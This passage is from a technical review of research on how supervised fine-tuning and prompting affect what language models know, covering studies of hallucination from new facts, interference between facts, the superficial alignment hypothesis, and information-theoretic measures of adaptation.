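The three researchers argue that style and facts don't differ in kind. Writing in British English can mean writing as if one were British. A model could go slightly further and write as an athlete competing for England, and then as if England had won the 2025 World Cup. A model that does this consistently behaves just like one that has learned the false fact that England won, and it is hard to say when style became knowledge. The results for personas support this argument, since facts about a persona were not clearly easier to learn than facts about the outside world. But the models learned personas only through role-play, so this comparison covers just one training format.

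Their argument is consistent with the mathematics of training, which applies the same loss to a tone and to a fact. But that doesn't make facts easy to teach. By their estimate, a tone requires about five bits of information, while a useful body of knowledge contains thousands of facts, many of them numbers and most available only in articles. The practical difference between teaching a tone and teaching facts is therefore large, even if there is no sharp boundary.

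### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

To find out how new facts affect old ones, researchers first need to know which facts the model already has. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to sort facts by whether a model already has them, and applied it to Google's PaLM 2-S base model using questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

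For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with a different set of four solved examples. They collected the model's most probable answer to each prompt along with 16 randomly sampled ones, which gave 170 answers per question. They then assigned the question to one of four categories:

| Category | The model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer correct with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
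| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer correct with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Most probable answer always wrong, but some sampled answers correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

These categories describe what the model can recall, so an Unknown fact could still be stored in a form that none of the prompts retrieved. But after tuning on other facts, the model never answered more than 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly, so most of these facts were probably either missing or stored in a way that ordinary tuning couldn't make usable.

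### New facts are slow to learn

Gekhman and colleagues then built tuning sets of equal size with different proportions of Unknown facts. The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones (the other three categories together). Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Leaving out the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. Developers who stop training at the peak may therefore get a model that has learned how to answer but has learned few of the new facts.

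After 50 passes, the model could answer every training question. More ordinary runs leave some training examples unlearned. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on the examples used to train them. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, asked it five times, and counted the example as unlearned if the model never answered correctly. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples remained unlearned after the training loss had levelled off.

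This figure may be too low, because a model guessing at random each time among four options would be right at least once in five tries about 76% of the time, so the test would miss many unlearned examples. It could also be too high if some models had learned an answer but didn't select it in the new format.

Xue and colleagues traced the failures to five causes. The base model may lack background knowledge that an example requires, or it may have firmly learned something that contradicts the example. Examples may contradict each other, training on later examples may overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones, and rare or complicated examples may need more training than they get.

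One experiment tested the effect of missing background knowledge by continuing pretraining on about 20 documents per unfamiliar subject, mixed with general text, and then repeating the original instruction tuning. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9.4 to 14.1 points, while tuning for longer barely helped. The documents may have stated some of the tested answers directly, so the gain doesn't prove that the instruction examples had become easier to learn. But it suggests that continued pretraining can supply knowledge that repeating a short answer does not.

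### Learning them damages older answers

The Unknown facts that PaLM did learn came at a cost. Gekhman and colleagues summarised it with a linear equation:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of tuning examples, and the two $N$s are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers to questions outside the tuning set. If half the examples are Unknown, learning all the Unknown ones should lower accuracy by about $8.3 \times 0.5 \approx 4.2$ points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes, almost exactly the predicted drop.

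The damage also extended to types of questions absent from the tuning data, so teaching a model where an obscure place is could make it answer incorrectly about who founded a company. Researchers often call such false answers hallucinations, and in these experiments the term usually means a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before tuning.

The average understates the harm to well-known facts. When PaLM was trained only on Unknown facts, its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was still 95.6% at the best stopping point but fell to 55.8% after 50 passes.

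Tuning on suitable facts had the opposite effect. After training on MaybeKnown facts, the model answered 69.9% of other MaybeKnown questions correctly, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. Both tuning sets taught the same short-answer format, and neither contained the answers to these questions, so the improvement must have come from better access to facts the model already held. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but that tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of examples affects how well a model can use what it knows.

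### Why new facts interfere with old ones

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it throughout training on held-out HighlyKnown facts.

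Within one or two passes, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had learned the question format and scored 93% on the held-out facts. As it learned the Unknown facts, its score fell by about 15 points, then levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. Without Unknown facts in the training data, the score stayed stable and ended at 95.8%, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

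Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Training on unfamiliar facts might teach a model to answer even when it hasn't learned the answer. The new facts might use up limited storage space. Or the changes that store a new fact might also alter similar facts learned earlier.

To compare these explanations, they taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", built from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. At one million facts, training on the realistic names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while training on the identifiers never lowered it by more than about 4 points.

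Limited storage can't explain this, because both sets contained the same number of facts. The model was also unlikely to run out of storage. Naming a country takes less than 8 bits, so a million of these facts need under 8 million bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the model could hold about 3 billion bits.

The researchers also made names that were only partly realistic, and the damage rose with the similarity between a new name and real ones. They measured similarity inside the untuned model as the cosine of the angle between its representations of invented places and real cities:

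| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall on held-out facts after learning 10,000 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this with a simplified model of memory. The network represents each place as a vector $k$ and each possible answer as a vector $u$. When it takes a training step on a new place $j$ with answer $a$, the score of any answer $y$ for an old place $h$ changes by

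$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u} \rangle\,\langle k_j,\; k_h \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan slightly toward Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random identifier overlaps much less with Milan, so it pushes the answer less. One such push rarely matters, but thousands can add up until a wrong country overtakes Italy.

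This doesn't completely rule out the guessing explanation, because identifiers look so different from names that a model might learn to guess only when it sees an identifier. Still, the model's internal representations of held-out places changed about twice as much after training on realistic names as after training on identifiers, which fits interference better.

### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

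Kaplan and colleagues tried two remedies, starting with training only some of the parameters. A language model's attention layers pass information between tokens, while its feed-forward layers process each token separately. The other remedy, self-distillation, keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
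|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary tuning | about 91% |
| All parameters, no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model to answer questions without storing the new facts, so learning a format and learning facts are at least partly separable. Developers who want the facts need self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts, freeze a copy, and then continue with the loss

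$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

The added term grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Adding this term reduced the fall in accuracy from about 15 points to about 2. Keeping the parameters close to their earlier values worked much less well. Most of the damage from learning facts by fine-tuning is therefore avoidable.

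The researchers also tuned the model on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The base model answered 82.0% of held-out factual questions correctly. The best score in any of these runs was 86.9%, presumably because some tuning made existing facts easier to recall. With ordinary tuning, the model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures response quality, rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, but its factual accuracy ended at 79.5%.

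Something similar may have contributed to convergence in the Chinese LLaMA experiment. All the models were trained on the same 950,000 ChatGPT answers, which must have included many facts they didn't know. A model with more knowledge had more of it to lose, so the tuning may have narrowed real differences between models. We can't confirm this from the published scores, because they don't show whether a model kept or lost individual facts during training.

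### More examples, worse answers

A small amount of tuning data can work best for factual questions. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, sorted facts about places into five levels by how often a model completed them correctly. They then tuned five Llama models for one pass on 60 or more facts from a single level. Accuracy usually peaked at 240 examples, and models tuned on 1,920 did up to 14% worse.

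That figure seems to combine the effects of the kind of fact and the amount of data, because it compares 1,920 facts that Llama 3 8B never completed correctly with 240 that it completed 25% to 50% of the time. Increasing the never-completed facts from 240 to 1,920 lowered accuracy by 8.9 points. The same increase in partly known facts lowered it only from 59.3% to 58.8%, so the kind of fact mattered more than the amount of data.

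Ye and colleagues then undid part of the training. They found the parameters that had changed most and set them back to their original values, with these results for Llama 3 8B after training on 1,920 examples:

| Share of parameters restored | Trained on never-completed facts | Trained on partly known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 58.8% |
| 1% | 46.7% | 59.9% |
| 5% | 49.9% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 54.8% | 62.2% |
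| 40% | 55.4% | 60.0% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Restoring a fifth of the parameters to their values before fine-tuning undid more than 90% of the total change and improved the answers. The researchers conclude that up to 90% of the updates did nothing to improve the model's knowledge. When they restored 60% of the parameters, accuracy collapsed, perhaps because the remaining changes worked only alongside ones they had undone.

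The recovery doesn't show whether tuning had erased the old facts or only blocked access to them, because restoring original parameters could reverse either effect.

The two studies also differ on when the damage appears. PaLM's accuracy suffered little until it had learned many Unknown facts, which took more than 5 to 10 passes through the training data. The Llama models got worse after just one pass. Perhaps training on a fact can disturb a model's other answers even before the model has learned that fact. The studies also used different models and training settings, which may be enough to explain the difference.

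### Facts that remain but become harder to reach

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on whether models retain old facts in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught a Qwen2.5 model about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining. Half of those served as known examples during later tuning, and the other half appeared only in the test. The remaining 1,000 people, whom the model had never seen, supplied the unknown facts.

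The researchers tuned the model on questions about all four attributes. When every question about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for the test group fell by more than half. Even a few unknown facts caused serious damage if the tuning data contained no known facts of the same type, but mixing in such known facts made the damage much smaller. The risk therefore depends on more than the overall proportion of new facts.

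Dang and colleagues also measured the model's attention to the person's name as it began its answer. Both attention to the name and accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose. A model that makes little use of the name can only base its answer on the rest of the question. When they added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' output, much of the damage disappeared, although attention to the name did not recover in every test.

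The paper's most informative test compared two models trained on the same mixture, in which 20% of the examples were known facts and the rest were unknown. One model got the examples in random order, and the other got all the known facts last. The second model did much better, almost matching a model trained only on known facts. The known examples didn't include the people in the test, so this final stage couldn't have retaught the tested facts. The model must have retained them while training on the unknown facts.

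*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports a similar recovery in a model trained only on new facts. The model's recall of old facts collapsed, then returned as training on the same new facts continued. Nothing in the training data could have restored the old facts, so the model must still have held them. Recall then declined again, more slowly, which may have been real forgetting. In a pretrained language model, recall recovered only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers, so developers can't rely on longer training to restore it.

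Sometimes a fine-tuned model can still recall a fact easily, and only the form of its answer has changed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. Its score on TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its score on the non-medical parts of MMLU rose slightly. The researchers examined 300 TriviaQA questions that only the untuned model had answered correctly. For 77% of them, the tuned model's answer was too long or in the wrong format for an exact match. When four solved examples were added to the prompt, the tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

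Format can't explain much of the damage in Gekhman's and Kaplan's experiments, because those models were trained and tested on the same kind of short question and answer. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have become worse at recalling some facts without losing them. A wrong answer after fine-tuning can therefore have at least three causes. The model may have lost the fact and need to learn it again, it may have trouble recalling the fact and need to train on some familiar ones, or it may just need a better prompt.

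The wording of the new examples also affects how far the damage spreads. When Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts in one reasoning task, its accuracy on that task fell by 25.6%. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on a task with a different meaning but 89% of the same tokens, and by 6.7% on a task with the same meaning but only 62% of the same tokens. A model tuned on new facts may therefore give worse answers to unrelated questions simply because they are worded like the tuning data.

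### Tuning only on what the model knows

Developers can remove unfamiliar facts from the tuning data to avoid the harm they may do. Gekhman and colleagues instead replaced the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the questions in the tuning set were Unknown, the model declined to answer about four in ten test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right. This accuracy was the same after 50 passes through the tuning data as at the best stopping point, so the relabelling had prevented the usual drop.

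Ordinary instruction data is harder to clean, because one long answer can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each answer in a set of 3,468 conversations into separate claims. For each factual claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer supporting it and no more than two produced one contradicting it. For Qwen3 4B, about 79% of the factual claims passed. The other model then rewrote the answers without the claims that failed.

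They tested the result by asking for biographies of 500 people and checking each claim against Wikipedia:

| Measure | Original tuning data | Known claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies the model declined to write | 4 | 252 |
| Claims that Wikipedia supported | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of checked claims that Wikipedia supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

By these figures, the number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but the model also gave half as many correct facts. Its average score on programming, mathematics and other general tests fell by only 0.9 points.

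Becker and colleagues tested the cause directly by varying the share of known facts in the tuning data while keeping the prompts and the 302 refusals the same. Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the model's claims when all the facts in the tuning data were known, 39.5% when half were, and 39.1% when none were. Most of the benefit came from removing the last half of the unknown facts. The model tuned only on known facts also declined to write 214 biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the other versions. Removing claims from tuning data can't give a model new facts, so the cleaned data apparently changed when the model answered.

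## How little information is needed to adapt a pretrained model

If tuning mostly changes how and when a model uses what it already knows, a small amount should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. Several research groups have therefore looked for the smallest change that does this. A very small change can't add many new facts, so almost everything the adapted model knows must have come from pretraining.

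### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining. They predicted that a rather small set of examples should therefore be enough to teach it the right format.

To test it, they tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the answers shared the tone of a helpful assistant. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens, and LLaMA's pretraining text was nearly two million times as long.

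Crowd workers compared the model, also called LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's (an OpenAI model trained on human feedback) in 65%. It usually did better than a LLaMA of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. When a smaller LLaMA was tuned on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT rated its answers no higher. Adding 30 sample dialogues to LIMA's original thousand examples raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%, though so few dialogues can hardly have taught the model the subjects of the test conversations.

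These results are all ratings of open-ended answers, so they show that a format can be taught with few examples but provide little evidence about what the model knew. In one of the published conversations, LIMA first writes that Neil Armstrong took the famous first step on the Moon. When asked for more detail, it writes that Buzz Aldrin stepped out first and Armstrong followed. Even if a thousand examples are enough to teach style, a million might still teach facts. The flat ratings are ambiguous in the same way as the convergence in the Chinese LLaMA experiment.

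### A prompt and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, left the parameters alone. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three sample answers in front of every question, 1,011 tokens in all. The samples cover renewable energy, a police interrogation and a friend who stole money. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5, with these results for factuality:

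| Model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.50 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |

The smaller Llama's factuality score rose by a full point without any change to its parameters, and the three sample answers in its prompt can't have supplied the facts for 800 requests. Either the prompt helped the model use facts it already had, or GPT-4 rated its answers as more factual because they were better written. A similar rise after instruction tuning therefore isn't evidence of new knowledge.

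Lin and colleagues also introduced the token comparison that Ghosh and colleagues later applied to LoRA. In 1,000 answers from Llama 2's chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and these were mostly words such as "However" and "Thank". Most of the factual words were ones the base model would also have chosen.

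The comparison favors the base model, because the earlier part of the chat model's answer may contain clues to the rest. As with LoRA, small changes can also matter, since a few changed tokens can be enough to get a fact wrong. Lin and colleagues describe such a case. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the base Mistral model with the URIAL prompt correctly gave the new name, while the tuned version began with "No" and then denied the change.

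Prompting also falls short of tuning on harder tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, in which a model judge scores answers to a question and a follow-up. Llama 2 70B with URIAL nearly matched its official tuned version (7.11 against 7.20), but the gap was larger for Llama 3 70B (6.40 against 8.74) and the base version of GPT-4 (6.50 against 8.99). Most of GPT-4's deficit came from the follow-up questions, and URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. Adding follow-ups to the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the follow-up questions from 5.31 to 6.44.

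They also found that part of URIAL's success came from the settings for picking each token. With those settings, a base Mistral model scored 6.61 on first questions with no samples, and 7.00 with URIAL. Adding samples stopped helping after 10 to 30. The official versions were instruction-tuned on far more than a few thousand examples, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining gap is in style, skill or knowledge.

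### Tasks on which more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, consider the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, programming, instruction-following and questions that take two steps to answer. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

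$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. (This can't continue for ever, since accuracy stops at 100%.) Errors of format mostly disappeared within 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling.

Their most striking result comes from tuning Llama 3 8B on two different sets of 1,000 examples and testing both versions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o also judged which model's answer was better:

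| Tuning data | Correct answers | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 LIMA examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 mathematics examples | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that solved less than a third as many problems. But it favoured the more accurate model on two-step factual questions, by 57% to 20%, so ratings aren't always this misleading.

Mathematics is a skill, so the researchers tested knowledge separately with 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question and a two-step one. Asked directly, the model had to name the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The two-step question asked for that artist's father. They tested the base model and a version already tuned on two-step reasoning, using examples with no information about these events:

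| Model | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 12% |
| Base, tuned on the events | 65% | 37% |
| Reasoning-tuned | 32% | 27% |
| Reasoning-tuned, then tuned on the events | 81% | 55% |
| Reasoning-tuned, with the event in the prompt | 86% | 71% |

The direct questions were also the tuning examples, so the first column partly measures memorisation. The third row also shows that a model can get a fair number right without the events. For example, the answer to the Spotify question is Miley Cyrus, whose song came out in January 2023, early enough for a model to make a good guess.

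The two-step questions are a better test because the model never trained on them. Instruction tuning on the events raised the reasoning-tuned model's score by 28 points, nearly two-thirds of the 44-point gain from having the event in the prompt. Training on the events as plain text for three passes worked less well. The base model trained this way scored only 35% on direct questions and 16% on two-step ones.

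This refutes the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues read it, that a model gets all its knowledge from pretraining. It doesn't refute the original claim that the knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, since a hundred events add very little to what Llama 3 knows.

### Task complexity

Arguments of this kind are hard to settle while nobody has defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues propose a measurement instead in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They treat a task $T$ as a collection of inputs, each with some probability of coming up, and a rule for scoring outputs. A computer program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches it:

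$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of grade-school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to cope with English as well as arithmetic. Now suppose that the program may use a trained model's parameters $\theta$ without counting them towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

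The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

No procedure can calculate these quantities in general, because confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, and some of those run forever. But any program that reaches the target is at least as long as the shortest one, so the experiments give upper bounds on $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The researchers had no good way to estimate the complexity without a model, so they couldn't calculate the difference.

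They built programs that contained either a prompt, a set of training examples on which the program tunes the model before answering, or the finished weights of an adapter. They compressed prompts and examples with the model itself, so that a text to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the training loss in different units. Predictable phrases take up almost no space, while a name to which the model gives a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits. The program's length also includes the Python script that runs everything, but not the standard software libraries it calls.

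### What short programs achieve

The researchers mostly started from checkpoints at the end of the main pretraining stage, before the midtraining in which Olmo 3's developers added instruction data. With no help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. Short programs changed this a great deal:

| Model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
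| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 3,992 bits | 34.4, up from 22.6 |
| All three models, instruction-following (IFEval) | just over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) | each model's highest |

The translation scores measure overlap with a human translation. The shortest program is 4,358 bits long. If it was a prompt, as most of the shortest programs were, the script for the prompting methods took up 3,704 of those bits, leaving only 654 for the prompt itself. That isn't enough to teach a model arithmetic, so Olmo must have been able to do most of it already.

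Following simple instructions took thousands of times as many bits as mathematics, but the comparison is uneven because 10 million bits bring IFEval to its maximum score, while 4,358 bits leave GSM8K below its own. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, the researchers put the maximum at 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for instruction-following.

A better method could still shorten all these lengths. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an adapter with 13 parameters, or 208 bits, which raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised tuning with 13 parameters reached only 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised tuning makes a model learn every detail of the sample answers, relevant or not, while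 a reward only marks which answers were right.

The 208-bit figure excludes the code that applies the adapter, and the model had already been instruction-tuned. The 15-point gain also depends on the test set-up. Morris and colleagues quote another team's evaluation in which the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before the adapter was trained, so part of the gain may be due to answer format. On a harder set of competition problems, though, training 13 parameters raised the score from 30.0% to 54.5%.

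Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated their measurements on post-trained models and found that programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. Before post-training, SmolLM3 needed a program of 50 billion bits, in effect a complete new set of parameters, to reach its best mathematics score. They interpret this to mean that post-training makes what the model learned in pretraining easier to reach.

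The evidence for that is weaker than it looks because, as the researchers point out, developers had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in these models' post-training. A model already trained on a task needs little further training on it, whether the earlier training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training. Tuning the pretrained model on the full set of mathematics examples had not raised its score that high, so post-training probably added some skill as well.

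### Testing the reply to Raghavendra

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the objection about growing data doesn't account for the target score. A task can require very little information to reach a good score but much more to reach the best possible score. Olmo 3 32B scored 78.4% with a program the size of a photograph, and their largest programs barely improved on that.

A rough calculation supports them. Their mathematics training set has 395,000 examples and compresses to about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per example. At that rate, the 100 examples in Raghavendra's smallest mathematics run would take up 7,600 bits, and all 7,500 examples about 570,000 bits. The true figures may be several times higher, because the larger set compresses well due to its many rewordings of the same problems. Even then, the 7,500 examples would fit in a megabyte. The two sets of results therefore don't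 conflict, because accuracy can keep rising with more examples while the total information stays small.

However, the reply works partly by changing the claim. If the hypothesis is only that many tasks need little information, no single task can refute it. The reply also doesn't address the news events. A program's length limits how much knowledge it can add, but even a short program can add some. At 10 bits each, a hundred new facts would take 1,000 bits, less than a quarter of the 4,358-bit program. By this measure, teaching them would count as a superficial change, even though they were all new to the model.

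### The cost of style and the cost of facts

Grade-school mathematics, translation and instruction-following all draw mainly on skills, so the main experiments don't show how much information it takes to give a model knowledge of the world. For facts that have nothing to do with one another, simple arithmetic gives a fair idea. Choosing one of ten equally likely tones takes

$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

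Suppose instead that a model must learn 4,000 unrelated facts, each with 1,024 equally likely answers. Each fact takes 10 bits, so together they take

$$4{,}000 \times 10 = 40{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

or about 12,000 times as much as the tone. This helps explain why Gemini picked up a tone so much more easily than a year's news.

For random facts like these there is a lower bound too. The 4,000 questions have $2^{40{,}000}$ possible sets of answers, and there are fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits. Nearly all of those sets therefore have no program much shorter than 40,000 bits, and a pretrained model can't help with facts that nothing in its training bears on. Accepting some errors saves less than one might hope. If a share $e$ of the answers may be wrong, each fact still needs about

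$$\log_2 1024 - H(e) - e \log_2 1023, \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. At 72.2% accuracy, the score Olmo reached in mathematics, that is 6.4 bits per fact and about 25,500 in total. Olmo got there with 4,358 bits because the mathematics was mostly in the model already.

Real facts usually take fewer bits to store, because a model can partly guess them. Even 40,000 bits is only 5 kilobytes, which would fit in 20,000 parameters at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. A program of the length at which instruction-following peaked could list the answers for a million such facts. So an adaptation's small size, whether a few kilobytes or a megabyte, doesn't show that it contains no knowledge.

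The length of a program also doesn't show how much training it would replace. A million facts take up 10 million bits, but if a model needed to see each fact as many times as in the planted-fact experiments, learning them all would take between 1.4 billion and 50 billion tokens of text.

### Where tuning changes a model

A change might also be superficial in that it affects only the last steps of a model's processing. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral layer by layer. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the similarity between the two versions' internal representations (where 1 means the same structure) stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end. When they tuned the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the weights of the last layer changed about twice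 as much as those of the early layers. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a similar result for BERT, an older language model.

The layers that change most aren't necessarily the most important. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues placed adapters in only the second of five equal groups of layers, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. The best group varied with model size, so some of that advantage may come from choosing the best group after seeing the scores. The researchers also swapped groups of layers between the base and tuned versions, which changed MMLU scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Instruction tuning apparently changed very little of what MMLU measures, wherever the model stores it.

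They suggest that new knowledge from tuning is stored in the middle layers, but this is a conjecture because they didn't teach the models any identifiable new facts. They also measured weight changes only in the attention layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that instruction tuning changes the feed-forward layers of Llama models substantially more than the attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned almost no new facts when they trained only its attention layers, so a study of attention weights alone could miss the changes most relevant to knowledge.

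Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another to test the effect of changes more directly. When the models judged whether statements containing "not" were true, a simple classifier could read the right answer from every model's internal state almost perfectly, but several base models answered badly. Post-training corrected their answers, mainly through changes to the middle layers. On another task, telling human-written German texts from AI-written ones, post-training made the answers slightly worse on average, through changes to the early layers.

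In both tasks, post-training mostly changed how the models used information they already represented to produce an answer. This fits the hypothesis, but the changes also affected earlier layers, not just the final ones, and could make a judgment considerably better or worse. A small amount of data was enough to steer these changes. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the tuning data, the model got better at recognising AI-written newspaper and textbook passages, but in chat messages it tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa.

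## Tests of whether a wrong answer means missing knowledge

A closed-book test score alone doesn't show whether a model never stored a fact or stored it but can't produce it when asked. Two models could both stop improving at 60% on the same test, one because it never stored the other 40% of the facts and the other because it stored them but can't produce them.

### Ten questions for every fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* separates the two cases with a benchmark called WikiProfile. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and wrote ten questions about each fact. After heavy filtering, 2,150 facts remained. Each fact links a subject to an object that appears later in the passage.

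Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model must continue the passage, which is cut off just before the object. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished last sentence, because chat models are often poor at continuing a text.

Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the object ("direct" questions) and two ask for the subject ("reverse" questions). In each pair, one question is worded much like Wikipedia and the other is more conversational. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

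Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, and a grader model marked the answers. The grade for a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}}$$

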